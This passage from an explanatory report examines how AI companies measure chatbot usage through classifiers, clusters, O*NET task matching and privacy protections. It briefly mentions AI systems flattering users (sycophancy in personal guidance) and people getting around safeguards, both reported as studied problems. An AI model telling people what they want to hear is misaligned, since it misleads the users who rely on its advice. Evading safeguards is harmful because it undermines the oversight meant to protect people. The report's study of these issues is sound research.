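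The consumer figures exclude business plans, which is probably the most important omission for anyone studying work. When a company buys ChatGPT for its staff, their work messages drop out of those figures, but their personal messages may stay. The measured share of work messages can then fall even if people use ChatGPT more at work, which may explain part of the decline between 2024 and 2025. OpenAI publishes separate figures for organizations, called Enterprise Signals.

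Finally, Signals omits Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so it misses programmers who have switched from chat to the agent. In February, OpenAI's data page warned only that leaving out enterprise messages would understate business use. The October version, OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), also lists Codex as an omission and says that the figures probably underrepresent technical use. As more coding moves to agents, the share of technical help in Signals could keep falling even as OpenAI's models write more code.

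### Fixed labels compared with open clusters

Fixed labels are better than Clio's clusters for measuring change. "Translation" has the same definition in July 2024 and September 2026, so an analyst can plot its share over time. Clio creates new clusters with each run, so a cluster that seems to have grown may only include messages that an earlier run would have put in a different one. Fixed labels still depend on the model that applies them. If OpenAI replaced GPT-5 mini with a model that interpreted the prompts differently, it would have to relabel the old messages to keep the series consistent, which it could do only for messages it still had.

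Labels also reveal less about individuals than summaries do. The topic classifier can only choose from 24 labels, none of which contains a name or an address, whereas a two-sentence Clio summary could include either by mistake. OpenAI's O\*NET classifier is less restricted, because it must also write a sentence explaining its choice of work activity. That sentence could repeat a private detail that the earlier scrubbing missed. The public files contain only the activity codes, with rare ones combined under "Other IWA" (intermediate work activity).

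Fixed labels can hide a new use, as a "gardening" label would hide a rise in beekeeping questions. Once Clio has found a new use, someone can write a label to count it every month.

Growth in the "other" category could in principle show that OpenAI's list is out of date. But in the topic prompt, OpenAI tells the model that "other" should be "pretty rare", which encourages the model to fit unfamiliar requests into familiar categories. The list can also be too coarse for some questions. OpenAI used a separate classifier with 53 categories to measure how many different things people tried after signing up.

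## How conversations are matched to jobs and tasks

Anthropic, Google and Microsoft match conversations to the occupations and tasks in O\*NET, a US government database, because categories such as "writing" or "technical help" show little about which jobs AI is changing. The government also publishes pay and employment figures for these occupations, so researchers can compare AI use with the wider economy. Anthropic has used O\*NET since February 2025 in the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude.

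### From a conversation to an occupation

O\*NET has nearly 20,000 task statements, too many to fit in one prompt. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses Clio's method of building hierarchies to arrange them in a tree. The tree has 12 broad tasks at the top, 474 in the middle and the original statements at the bottom.

Suppose a florist's website charges customers twice for delivery. She pastes the code into Claude, tries its correction, reports the error message that appears, and gets a second correction that works. Her conversation reaches an occupation in five steps:

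1. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, decides whether the conversation could possibly involve an occupational task. It answers yes, as it probably would for a hobbyist with the same problem.
2. Claude chooses the best of the 12 broad tasks, here the one for information technology.
3. It chooses a middle-level task. One covers building and maintaining software and websites, another covers programming and debugging, and either would do.
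4. It chooses one statement below that, such as modifying software to correct errors.
5. A program divides the conversation equally among all the occupations that share the statement.

The number of conversations credited to occupation *o* is therefore

$$N_o = \sum_{t \in T_o} \frac{n_t}{m_t},$$

where $T_o$ is the set of its tasks, $n_t$ is the number of conversations matched to task *t*, and $m_t$ is the number of occupations that share the task. If four occupations shared the florist's task, each would get a quarter of her conversation.

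All four would count as computing jobs, although no programmer was involved, because the prompt asks which task the assistant performed, not what the user does for a living. In the first edition, 23% of the conversations that passed the initial screening had nothing to do with work, and someone planning their own meals counted towards dietitians. The method also ignores difficulty, so a request for a basic omelette recipe can count as a cook's task.

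Claude can also choose the wrong branch of the tree. If the best statement for the florist's problem is under the middle-level task that Claude rejected, it never appears among Claude's options. Human reviewers checked 150 conversations and found Claude's choice acceptable in 95.3% of them at the top level, 91.3% at the middle level and 86% at the bottom level.

Many O\*NET task statements also overlap. For example, one describes troubleshooting hardware and software problems, and another describes initial debugging to find the source of a breakdown. To see how much this matters, Handa and colleagues repeated the analysis by matching whole Clio clusters, rather than single conversations, to tasks. The correlation between the two sets of results was at least 0.95 for broad occupational categories, but as low as 0.70 for occupations and 0.47 for tasks. Findings about computing jobs in general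 are therefore much more reliable than findings about a particular task.

The first edition covered a million Free and Pro conversations from one week in December 2024. Computing and mathematical occupations accounted for 37.2% of use. About 36% of occupations showed use in at least a quarter of their tasks, but only 4% showed use in at least three quarters. Physical therapy just reached a quarter, with use in research and patient education but not in hands-on treatment. A task counted only if it appeared in at least 15 conversations from at least five accounts, so a larger sample would have made AI use look more widespread.

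### Automation and augmentation

Anthropic also has Claude assign each conversation to one of five patterns of interaction, which it puts into two groups:

- **Automation:** the user hands over a task with little further discussion ("directive"), or mainly reports results such as error messages ("feedback loop").
- **Augmentation:** the user refines Claude's work over several exchanges ("task iteration"), asks for an explanation ("learning"), or has Claude check their own work ("validation").

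The florist's conversation counts as automation because it is a feedback loop, even though she tested every correction herself. Economists usually use "automation" to mean that a machine replaces human labour, but these labels describe only the style of a conversation. If someone asks for a report in a single message and then spends an afternoon rewriting it in another program, Claude would still label the conversation directive.

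The first edition reported 43% automation and 57% augmentation. Anthropic's *Economic primitives* (2026), the January edition, gave the shares for January 2025 as 41% and 56%, with the remaining conversations fitting none of the five patterns. By August 2025, automation had risen to about 49% and overtaken augmentation, which suggested that people were increasingly handing over whole tasks. By November, automation had fallen to 45%, and augmentation was at 52%. Anthropic had meanwhile begun labelling conversations with a newer model and added features to Claude, so it is hard to tell how much users' habits had changed.

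### Countries and API traffic

The September 2025 edition added comparisons between places. Among the most overrepresented uses were travel planning in Hawaii, scientific research in Massachusetts and web development in India, according to Anthropic (2025). These were not the most common uses there, since software engineering led almost everywhere. To compare overall use, Anthropic introduced the Anthropic AI Usage Index (AUI):

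$$\text{AUI}_c = \frac{\text{country } c\text{'s share of Claude use}}{\text{country } c\text{'s share of the working-age population}}.$$

Denmark's value of 2.1 in the January 2026 edition means that people there used Claude about twice as much as would be expected from the country's population. Richer countries generally scored higher.

The September edition was also the first to cover first-party API traffic. In November 2025, about three quarters of API records counted as automation, compared with 45% of conversations in the Claude app. Businesses build automated systems on the API, but the form of the data may exaggerate the difference. Each API record is a single request and response with no link to earlier exchanges, so Claude has little chance of recognizing a user who is refining a draft.

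### Task success and time saved

The January 2026 edition introduced five "primitives", or basic measures of a conversation: task complexity, skills, purpose, autonomy and success. Claude supplies all five by answering questions about the transcript. Of all the measures in the Index, few are independent of its judgment:

| Measure | What it records | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The closest O\*NET statement | Claude's judgment |
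| Occupation | An equal share of each task's conversations | Arithmetic on the task labels |
| Automation or augmentation | The pattern of interaction | Claude's judgment |
| Complexity | Time needed with and without AI; whether there are several tasks | Claude's judgment |
| Skills | Education needed to understand the prompt and the reply; whether the user could have managed alone | Claude's judgment |
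| Purpose | Work, coursework or personal | Claude's judgment |
| Autonomy | How much Claude decides for itself, from 1 to 5 | Claude's judgment |
| Success | Whether Claude completed the task | Claude's judgment |
| Output (since June 2026) | What the user takes away, such as a document or an explanation | Claude's judgment |
| Country, time of day, account age, tokens | Metadata | The log |
| Views on AI and work (since June 2026) | Survey answers | Users |

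Autonomy differs from automation. A request to translate a paragraph into French counts as automation because the user hands over the whole task, but it involves little autonomy because Claude has few decisions to make.

Claude rated its own work as successful in 67% of app conversations and 49% of API records, often without information about what happened next. If the florist had left after the first correction, Claude would have had to rate the conversation from the code alone. Anthropic checked the new measures for the app against a researcher's ratings of a small set of chats on which users had left feedback. It describes the measures as "directionally accurate", meaning good enough to show which of two groups scores higher but not to give exact values.

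Time saved is the difference between two of Claude's estimates. For the average app conversation, Claude estimated that a competent professional would need 3.1 hours without AI and that the user spent 15 minutes with it. This implies that AI made the work 12 times faster, but only if every answer was usable. If users had to redo the work by hand for the third of conversations that were unsuccessful, the average time would be 0.25 + 0.33 × 3.1, or about 1.3 hours, and the work would be only 2.4 times faster. This still leaves out time spent checking answers after the chat. The true loss from failures could be larger, because Claude fails more often on long tasks, or smaller, because a failed attempt may still be useful. Claude's time estimates correlate with the actual time taken on software engineering tasks.

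### Experienced users and a wider range of tasks

The ten most common tasks made up 19% of app conversations in February 2026, down from 24% in November 2025, according to Anthropic's *Learning curves* (2026), the March edition. Almost every task had already appeared in an earlier sample, so people had not found many new kinds of work for Claude. Across all editions, people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in 49% of occupations, hardly more than before.

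Part of the fall came from programmers moving to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, whose requests appear in the API data. Claude Code splits a job into many small requests, and the Index labels each one separately. If the florist had used it, her one problem might have become a dozen records across several tasks. The mix of users in the app had also changed. Coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations, partly because students in some countries were on holiday, while personal use rose from 35% to 42% as more casual users signed up.

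The March edition also compared new users with those who had signed up at least six months earlier. The experienced users' conversations were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed. The gap shrank to about 3 points when Anthropic compared people doing the same narrow task, and was about 4 points after it also accounted for model, purpose and country. People may get better at using Claude with practice. The gap could also arise because people who had poor results left within six months and so are missing from the sample. Experienced users may also write clearer requests, which would make it easier for Claude to recognize a success.

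### Hourly data and a survey

Until 2026, each edition used samples from single weeks. For the June edition, Anthropic began sampling conversations continuously, so it could track use by the hour. Requests for recipes were 2.3 times as common at 6 p.m. as on average, and requests for sleep advice peaked at around 5 a.m. On 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. An edition based on that week alone would have overstated how often people usually ask Claude about tax.

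A new classifier identified the main output of each conversation. The most common outputs were explanations (17%), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%). The same type of output could involve very different amounts of human work. A typical blog post took 13 rounds of discussion in the chat app and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, but a single prompt in Claude Code.

Anthropic linked survey answers from about 9,700 users to samples of their sessions to compare people's jobs with the tasks in their chats. Managers made up 23% of respondents, but management tasks made up 4% of sessions. Managers evidently use Claude for tasks that O\*NET lists under other occupations.

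People who handed over more of their work to Claude were more optimistic about their pay and job prospects. They may simply have been more enthusiastic about AI already, although accounting for how long they had used Claude made little difference. The respondents were far from typical of workers, since only 12% were women and about 30% worked in computing or mathematics.

No later edition had appeared by mid-November, when Anthropic still gave 26 June as the date of the Index's last update.

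### Google's ATLAS

In July 2026, Google published *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026), a study of 14.65 million interactions from two weeks in April. The study combined data from the Gemini app, AI Mode (the chatbot in Google Search) and the Gemini API, but did not include the content of paid API requests.

Once personal information has been removed, a Gemini model classifies each interaction by whether it is part of someone's paid work. Job hunting does not count as paid work, so a cover letter would go into the non-work group. Gemini then summarizes each interaction, and a separate system groups similar summaries into clusters, much as Clio does. After Google discarded clusters with fewer than ten users, about 550,000 remained, averaging 27 interactions each.

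Gemini then matches the clusters to O\*NET. Anthropic finds the task first and divides it among occupations, but Google starts with the occupation. For the florist's cluster, Gemini would choose one of 34 groups of occupations, then an occupation such as web developer, and finally one of that occupation's tasks. Everyone in the cluster gets the same label, and a wrong occupation usually means a wrong task.

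To test the process, Google had Gemini invent 16,050 work requests based on known O\*NET tasks. The system found the right major occupational group for 72% of the resulting clusters, the right occupation for 42% and the exact task for 23%. Yet human raters judged 86% of the task labels on real clusters reasonable. Both results can be right because many task statements are nearly interchangeable. The 86% in Anthropic's first edition also measured acceptability, so it may include many near misses too.

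Google observed AI use in 68% of occupations, which together employ 88% of American workers. An occupation counted if at least 50 people in the worldwide sample used Gemini for its tasks, so the 68% does not mean that most workers in those occupations use AI. In the median occupation with observed use, people used Gemini for 21% of the tasks. This median leaves out the 29% of occupations in which no task reached the minimum of 25 users, and including them would lower it.

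Work use of Gemini was concentrated in non-routine cognitive tasks, which need judgment or creativity and are hard to reduce to rules. These make up 35% of O\*NET tasks but 65% of work interactions. Manual workers also used Gemini, with more than ten thousand conversations about car mechanics' tasks such as rewiring and testing parts. People tried to automate a task from start to finish in less than 10% of conversations about non-routine cognitive work, but in more than a quarter of those about routine cognitive work.

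More than 86% of conversations in the app and AI Mode were unrelated to work. Google matched these conversations to the American Time Use Survey, in which people record how they spend their day. The share of Americans' non-work AI conversations about government services and civic duties was almost 20 times the share of their time spent on those activities.

### Microsoft's Copilot studies

*Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study of 200,000 Bing Copilot conversations, labels the user's activities separately from the chatbot's. If someone asks how to print a document, for example, the user is operating office equipment, while the chatbot is teaching. In 40% of conversations, the two sets of activities had nothing in common. A system that records only what the chatbot does would match the printing question to trainers' jobs, even if an office clerk asked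 it.

### Why the automation rates differ

Anthropic's figure of 45% and Google's of less than 10% seem to contradict each other, but they measure different things:

| | Anthropic, November 2025 | Google, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the model labels | One conversation or API record | The summary of a cluster |
| What counts as automation | The user hands over a task or mainly reports results | The user wants AI to do a whole job task, or a major part of one |
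| Conversations covered | Work, coursework and personal | Work only |
| Automation rate | 45% in the app; about 75% in the API | Under 10% for non-routine cognitive work; over 25% for routine cognitive work |

The definitions probably matter most. Suppose a lawyer asks for a draft contract in one message and edits the result elsewhere. Anthropic would count this as automation because there was no further discussion. Google would call it "partial drafting" because the draft needs substantial work before the lawyer's task is complete. Google's use of clusters may lower its automation figure further. If a fifth of the conversations in a cluster attempt full automation, the cluster's label will probably describe the other four fifths.

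Products and users also affect the rate. Within Anthropic's data, it is much higher in the API than in the app. Many of Claude's users are programmers, who often hand over code to fix, whereas AI Mode is part of a search engine and attracts people looking for information. Google also left out Antigravity, its coding product. To measure how much each difference contributes, someone would have to apply both sets of labels to the same conversations.

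As Google concluded, ATLAS offers no evidence that AI is about to displace white-collar workers on a large scale. But the study left out most of the business systems and coding agents where such displacement would probably show up first.

### What models can do and what people ask of them

Economists have estimated how many tasks language models could affect, and usage data shows which tasks people already use them for. One well-known forecast was that language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks done by each of 80% of American workers. In Anthropic's first edition, 57% of occupations showed use in at least a tenth of their tasks. The comparison is rough because the first figure counts workers and the second counts occupations.

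Respondents to the June 2026 survey generally said that AI could do a larger share of their tasks than Anthropic had observed in Claude's data for their occupation, but a smaller share than language models could do in theory. They may have been better than average at finding uses for AI, or may have counted only the tasks they personally do.

A task may be missing from the logs because models cannot do it, people have not thought to ask, their employers forbid it, or they use another company's product. A task's presence does not prove that a model can do all of it, since "debugging" covers both fixing a missing bracket and reconstructing an entire program.

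Anthropic's staff show how much more heavily people can use the same technology. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reported that by August 2026, AI agents working with Anthropic employees were working six times as many hours as the employees. Human attention had become the limit, and even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced, so staff built tools to monitor the agents.

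Few workplaces are organized this way. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude, found that the most valuable uses often required reorganizing jobs around it. In such companies, how quickly managers change the work may affect the gap between what models can do and what people ask of them more than the next model does.

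## How far the usage figures can be trusted

Most published figures about AI use are counts of labels that a language model assigned to private text. The effect of labeling mistakes on these figures depends on how common the thing being counted is.

### How errors distort rare events

A classifier's sensitivity is the share of real cases it catches, and its specificity is the share of other conversations it correctly leaves alone. Together with the prevalence, they determine how many conversations it flags:

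$$\text{observed share} = \text{prevalence} \times \text{sensitivity} + (1 - \text{prevalence}) \times (1 - \text{specificity}).$$

Suppose 0.1% of chats involve fraud, and a classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. Out of a million chats, 1,000 involve fraud, and the classifier flags 900 of them. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,000, or 9,990 chats. It therefore flags about 1.1% of all chats, and only about 8% of those chats involve fraud. A company that published the 1.1% figure would overstate fraud by a factor of about eleven. The figure would also understate trends, because if fraud doubled, the flagged share would rise only from 1.09% to 1.18%. A classifier with the same error rates would give a much closer estimate for a use that makes up 30% of chats, since it would flag 27.7%.

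Solving the formula for the prevalence gives a correction called the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists use to allow for imperfect medical tests. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* sets out the derivation. With observed share $p$, sensitivity $s_e$ and specificity $s_p$, the estimated prevalence is

$$\hat{\pi} = \frac{p + s_p - 1}{s_e + s_p - 1}.$$

In the fraud example this is 0.00089 / 0.89, which gives the correct prevalence of 0.1%. But the example assumed that the analyst knew the specificity exactly. In practice analysts have to estimate it from hand-labelled conversations, and when the event is rare, a tiny error in that estimate can make the result useless. If the analyst believed the specificity was 99.1%, the same flags would imply a prevalence of 0.21%. At 98.9%, the implied prevalence would be negative. To measure the specificity to within a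 tenth of a percentage point, the analyst would need about 38,000 hand-labelled harmless conversations.

In *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, a letter about COVID-19 antibody surveys, Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020) point out that the correction often gives negative estimates and treats the test's accuracy as certain. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adapts the correction to language models and adds a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty about accuracy. The interval can be too wide to be useful. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), the correction reduced a difference between two test conditions from 11.3 to 3.2 percentage points, but with only 48 calibration examples per condition, the range of plausible values included zero.

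A usage figure can't be corrected for a classifier's errors if the classifier flags real cases and other conversations equally often, because the correction divides by the difference between those two rates, which is then zero. Correction also can't help when the classifier flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a model that checked conversations with transaction agents and caught about a fifth of the known problem patterns. In one setting it reported no problems, which gave no indication of how many there were.

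The calibration examples also have to resemble the conversations under study. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), reusing a calibration on other conversations means assuming that the judge makes errors at the same rates on them. Developers who keep staff from reading private chats usually calibrate on public ones, so they rely on this assumption. OpenAI's check on 149 WildChat conversations would have been too small to correct the figure for a rare category even if WildChat users were typical.

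### How to read Clio's clusters

Clio's open-ended clusters are even harder to turn into reliable counts. In August 2026, Anthropic published the guidance it had written for outside researchers who use the clusters.

When a facet requires an answer about every conversation, Claude will give one even if the conversation contains no evidence for it. In Anthropic's example, the facet is the user's attitude to running, and Claude may infer from a request for book recommendations that the user prefers sitting still and therefore dislikes running. Similarly, if a facet requires a criticism of Claude's behaviour, Claude will produce one for every conversation, and the results will suggest that it is constantly going wrong. Anthropic recommends allowing an answer such as "nothing notable", or first using a separate classifier to select the relevant conversations.

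Cluster names can also exaggerate harm. In Clio's naming prompt, Anthropic says that clusters which clearly describe harmful behaviour are "slightly preferred". This helps safety staff, who would rather check a false alarm than miss a real problem, but it misleads anyone who takes the names literally. Ordinary legal guidance may appear as "uncredentialed legal advice", and agreeing with a user as "uncritical sycophancy". A name tends to reflect the most worrying conversations in a cluster rather than the typical ones.

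Cluster size is also a poor measure of prevalence. Cluster boundaries shift between runs, and the roughly 10% of chats that span several topics are each counted in only one cluster. Small differences in how Claude words its summaries can split one topic into several clusters. Anthropic also merges clusters that are too small to release, so some clusters combine unrelated activities. It therefore recommends measuring prevalence with fixed categories and using clusters to explore what each category contains.

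Clio's published accuracy figures cover only the topics of conversations. Anthropic tells researchers not to cite them to support judgments about Claude's behaviour or users' emotions. For a study of emotion, Anthropic checked Claude's labels separately and found that most disagreements with the reference labels arose because Claude had rated the tone of the language, while the reference labels described the writer's opinion of the subject. Anthropic concluded that it could use Claude to track changes in tone within a conversation, which is a weaker claim than saying it could measure how people feel.

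Labels are easier to check against records that don't depend on a model's judgment. Anthropic compared its labels for Claude Code sessions with automatic records of whether any lines of code had changed. More than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code did show changes. Chat logs rarely contain independent evidence about emotions or the quality of advice.

### The 2026 pilot with outside researchers

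Anthropic wrote the guidance for a pilot in which three outside groups studied Claude usage through Clio. The groups were the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR. Anthropic believes this was the first time external researchers had run public, independent studies on an AI company's own usage data (*Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*, 2026).

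| | Stanford | Oxford | METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | How people work with AI | How people feel while using Claude | How much time coding agents save |
| Data | About 250,000 Claude.ai chats | About 250,000 Claude.ai chats | About 250,000 Claude Code conversations |
| Clusters Anthropic removed or edited | 1.9% | 3.33%, plus one entire facet | 1.8% |
| Share of conversations in them | 4.28% | 3.85% | 2.96% |
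| Full write-up by early December 2026 | Published in November | Unfinished | Unfinished |

The partnerships began in February. Each group wrote its own questions, tried them on WildChat and had one last chance to revise them. Anthropic then ran the questions on consumer conversations from April and May. METR's sample came only from users who let Anthropic train on their data, and it included conversations from before and after the release of a new Claude model so that METR could compare usage. Anthropic's staff read every cluster description before giving the results to the researchers, who never saw the conversations themselves. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London tried to identify users from the results but could not identify any.

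The contracts let Anthropic review the work for accuracy and for anything that could compromise user privacy, help people break its rules, or reveal its confidential information. Anthropic asked for some corrections to descriptions of its method. The groups were otherwise free to publish findings Anthropic might dislike, but Anthropic had the final say on which data they received.

According to Anthropic, it shared most of the clusters that described misuse and held back those that revealed how people had got around its safeguards. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), the Stanford paper by Shao, Zhao and colleagues, instead says that Anthropic removed conversations that broke its usage policies. The cut took out less than 5% of the data, so it should barely affect findings about ordinary work, but it could matter a great deal to someone studying misuse.

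Rights to withhold information can limit researchers much more when the subject is commercially sensitive. In a separate study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

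Anthropic's own researchers refine a question over several weeks, but the outside groups tested theirs on WildChat because each new set of Claude results would have needed another privacy review. With WildChat, they could compare answers with the actual text. However, WildChat's users do more casual and creative things than Claude's, and some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude data. Nobody could read the Claude conversations to find out why. Anthropic removed one of Oxford's facets because it strongly suspected that a badly phrased question had produced misleading clusters.

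The Stanford team also did little testing. For each facet, it labelled ten WildChat conversations by hand and compared its labels with those from Claude Haiku 4.5, which initially matched 56% of the time. The team then rewrote the prompts until the labels all matched on the same conversations. Because the prompts were tuned on those conversations, the match is weak evidence of accuracy on new ones. Even on ten new conversations, a classifier that is right only three quarters of the time would get a perfect score about once in 18 attempts.

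Another test, on 10,000 WildChat conversations, measured how evenly the labels were spread across the available categories. It could detect a prompt that gave nearly every conversation the same label, but random labels would have passed easily. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that they could not check their labels against the Claude data.

### What the groups found

Several of Stanford's main figures apply to only part of the sample of 249,834 chats. The last column converts them to shares of all chats:

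| Finding | Share reported | Chats it applies to | Share of all chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task is consequential or high-stakes | 56% | The 66% with an assessable task | 37% |
| The user leads and Claude assists | 72% | Nearly all | 71% |
| Claude teaches the user something | 67% | The 70% in which the user wants to learn or understand | 47% |
| Something slows the user's progress ("friction") | 49.7% | All | 49.7% |
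| The user actively tries to fix the friction | 78.7% | Those with friction | 39% |

Anthropic said in its summary of the first finding that over half of Claude conversations involved consequential tasks. The correct figure is 37% of all conversations, because a third of them had no task whose stakes Claude could assess. The bar for "consequential" is also fairly low, since the examples in the prompt include a client email that needs careful wording.

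The differences between subjects are more convincing than the totals. About 24% of legal and financial chats were high-stakes, while academic coursework ranked lowest. High-stakes chats averaged 12.4 turns, compared with 6.5 for trivial ones. Shao and colleagues plausibly interpret this as greater engagement when more is at stake, but a longer chat also gives Claude more chances to find evidence of high stakes.

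The Stanford study found that Claude did most of the work by itself in 18% of chats. A few months earlier, the Anthropic Economic Index had classified 45% of conversations in the same app as automation. Most of the gap is probably due to the two studies asking different questions. Under Stanford's definition, someone who gives precise instructions and accepts the first result can be leading the work, even if Anthropic would classify the same chat as automation. Stanford's figure also varied by task, with Claude working mostly alone in 59% of chats about making presentations but only 5% of those about personal medical guidance.

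Stanford defined friction broadly enough to include a request for clarification. In 42% of the chats with friction, a vague request and a misunderstanding by Claude made each other worse. Claude alone was the source in 39%, and the user alone in 19%. Friction was often productive, especially when users challenged Claude's reasoning, which led to a good outcome in 81.5% of cases. Claude also judged the outcomes, so this finding may partly reflect how well users seemed to be doing at the end of the chat.

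In Oxford's early results, users tended to be more positive when Claude was warm and to push back when it refused or disagreed. Absorption, frustration and enjoyment were also correlated with one another in much the same way as in a separate study of web browsing. But Claude inferred both its own warmth and the user's mood from the same transcript, so a friendly exchange could easily raise both ratings. The direction of any effect is also unclear, since cheerful users may elicit warmer replies.

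METR compared how long tasks took using different Claude models with Claude's estimates of how long they would have taken without AI. Its preliminary results suggest that newer models save more time. Claude's estimates correlated with known completion times from an earlier study of developers. That makes them useful for comparing models, but they could all be too high, which would exaggerate the time saved. People may also try different tasks when a new model comes out, which could skew the comparison.

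METR encountered another difficulty in *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026). When one agent starts another, the instructions it sends may look like messages a person typed. A check of 100 such messages from the study's most advanced user found no obvious mistakes, but the problem could grow as agents do more of the delegating.

### Surveys, donated chats and experiments

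Researchers outside the companies can ask people about their AI use. Surveys can collect information that logs usually lack, such as a person's job, their use of competing products and what they did with an answer. Anthropic, for example, needed its survey to discover how little managers use Claude for management tasks.

People are less reliable when they describe their own habits. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) compared participants' accounts with their chat histories and found that they underestimated how often they asked a model subjective personal questions. They ranked asking it to make a decision third among their uses, but it came first in their histories. Deliberating with it, which they ranked second, came second to last. A program labelled the histories, so classifier errors may explain some of the gap, but such a large reversal suggests that people misremember what they ask or prefer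 not to admit it.

Participants donated those histories by exporting their chats from the company and giving them to the researchers. Unlike users of Clio, researchers with donated chats can read the text and check their labels. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (Wang, Bilal and Zaman, 2026) used more than 1.1 million prompts from 2,626 paid American volunteers. The team hand-labelled 4,000 stretches of conversation as finance, health or something else, and trained a classifier on them. The data covered ChatGPT and Gemini, but Gemini accounted for only about 4% of the finance and health conversations.

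Donations also allow researchers to follow the same people over time. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 people obtained their chat histories through their right of access under European data protection law and donated them. Their conversations were longer, and covered longer periods, than those of WildChat users. Such data could show whether a person's questions changed as they gained experience, which Clio's separate random samples cannot show.

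People choose whether to donate their chat logs, so donors may not represent all users. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found that donors of logs from the companion service Character.AI were more likely to be single, to have used chatbots for longer and to disclose more about themselves. The study adjusted its results using a statistical model of who donates, but such a model can only use characteristics the researchers measured. The bias is not always large. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), donors and non-donors reported using ChatGPT about equally often, though everyone compared was already an established user taking part in online research.

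Donation studies miss people whose AI product has no convenient way to export chats. *Conversation-Level Evidence from India, Nigeria, Brazil, and Pakistan* (2026), a study of donated ChatGPT histories, excludes people who reach AI mainly through WhatsApp or a search engine. A company's records also omit use of products it does not run, but they do include users who would never sell their chats to a researcher.

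Experiments are the best way to find out whether AI saves time because they can compare similar work with and without it, but their results too can be skewed by who takes part. METR's first experiment found that AI made experienced open-source developers about 20% slower in early 2025. When METR tried again with newer tools, more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*). The people who gain most from AI may be the least willing to give it up, so the second experiment probably underestimated the benefit. Usage logs include these people but have no comparison group working without AI.

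### Companies reporting on themselves

The best argument for trusting a company's figures is that its records show what people actually did and cover far more users than any outside study. The company also relies on those records to decide what to build, so it has a reason to get them right. Companies also publish some unflattering results. For example, Claude rated its own work as successful in only 49% of API records. Anthropic also studied sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) when users asked for personal guidance, starting from a sample of a million chats. It reported an improvement there too, with the rate in relationship guidance half as high for Opus 4.7 as for Opus 4.6.

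On the other hand, a company chooses which questions to ask, how to define its terms and which results to release. Anthropic concedes that the labs' published analyses "often answer the lab's questions" rather than those of outside researchers. High estimates of time saved help to sell subscriptions, and evidence that AI assists workers rather than replacing them may ease pressure from politicians. A company can favour such results without falsifying anything. Anthropic's "over half" figure came from a real table, but it was a share of the wrong total.

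Publishing the underlying data and prompts helps with this kind of error. Anthropic released the outputs that the three groups received, and OpenAI has published most of its classification prompts. Outsiders can use these to recalculate a share or criticize a definition, but they cannot check whether a label matches the private conversation behind it. A change in the share of translation requests therefore deserves more trust than Claude's rating of its own success, which is harder to judge and more useful to Anthropic.

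OpenAI is taking a different approach to outside research with its Economic Research Exchange, launched in June 2026 to support studies of AI's effects on workers, firms and the wider economy. Under its request for proposals, each project receives a $25,000 grant, plus $7,500 a month for a research assistant. The researchers sign a non-disclosure agreement and analyse approved usage data themselves, but OpenAI will not share conversations "under any circumstances". On the application form, researchers could request data from ChatGPT, the API or Codex, whereas Anthropic's pilot excluded the API.

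The researchers control how they design and analyze their studies, but they must share intermediate findings with OpenAI and coordinate publication with it to ensure accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context". "Appropriate context" is vague and could give OpenAI more influence over how results are presented than Anthropic had in its pilot. In August, OpenAI announced the first cohort of 14 individuals and teams from universities including Chicago, Columbia and Yale. Projects can last up to a year, so some results may not appear until mid-2027.

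## Privacy by redaction and aggregation, and attacks on it

Companies combine four protections to publish findings without exposing the chats behind them. They redact names, phone numbers and similar details, summarize conversations instead of quoting them, and withhold results about groups so small that their members could be identified. A model or a person then checks the output for private details that the other steps missed.

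These protections usually work, but none has a proven limit on how much private information could leak. Anthropic considered methods with formal guarantees for Clio but found them hard to apply to a system that produces free text. It instead combined several imperfect protections, so that one might catch what another missed.

### Clio's four layers

Suppose Marta, the Vermont beekeeper, had also told Claude that she runs the only honey stall at her town's market. Clio has four chances to keep that out of an analyst's sight:

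1. The model that summarizes her conversation should leave out the stall, as it left out her name and her town.
2. Clio discards any cluster below its aggregation threshold, which counts accounts as well as conversations so that one person with a hundred similar chats cannot form a cluster alone.
3. The model that describes the cluster also has instructions to omit private information, and it cannot repeat anything that the first model dropped.
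4. Another model, the auditor, reads the finished descriptions, and Clio removes any cluster whose description contains private details.

Anthropic's definition of private information covers individuals and small groups, such as a village of 100 people or a business of 15. The auditor scores text from 1 to 5. Text that could identify an individual gets a 1, and text that could identify an organization or community gets a 2. Text that narrows the possibilities to a few thousand people gets a 3, which Anthropic considers acceptable. Anthropic's example of a 3 is an email inviting relatives to visit Springfield, Ohio.

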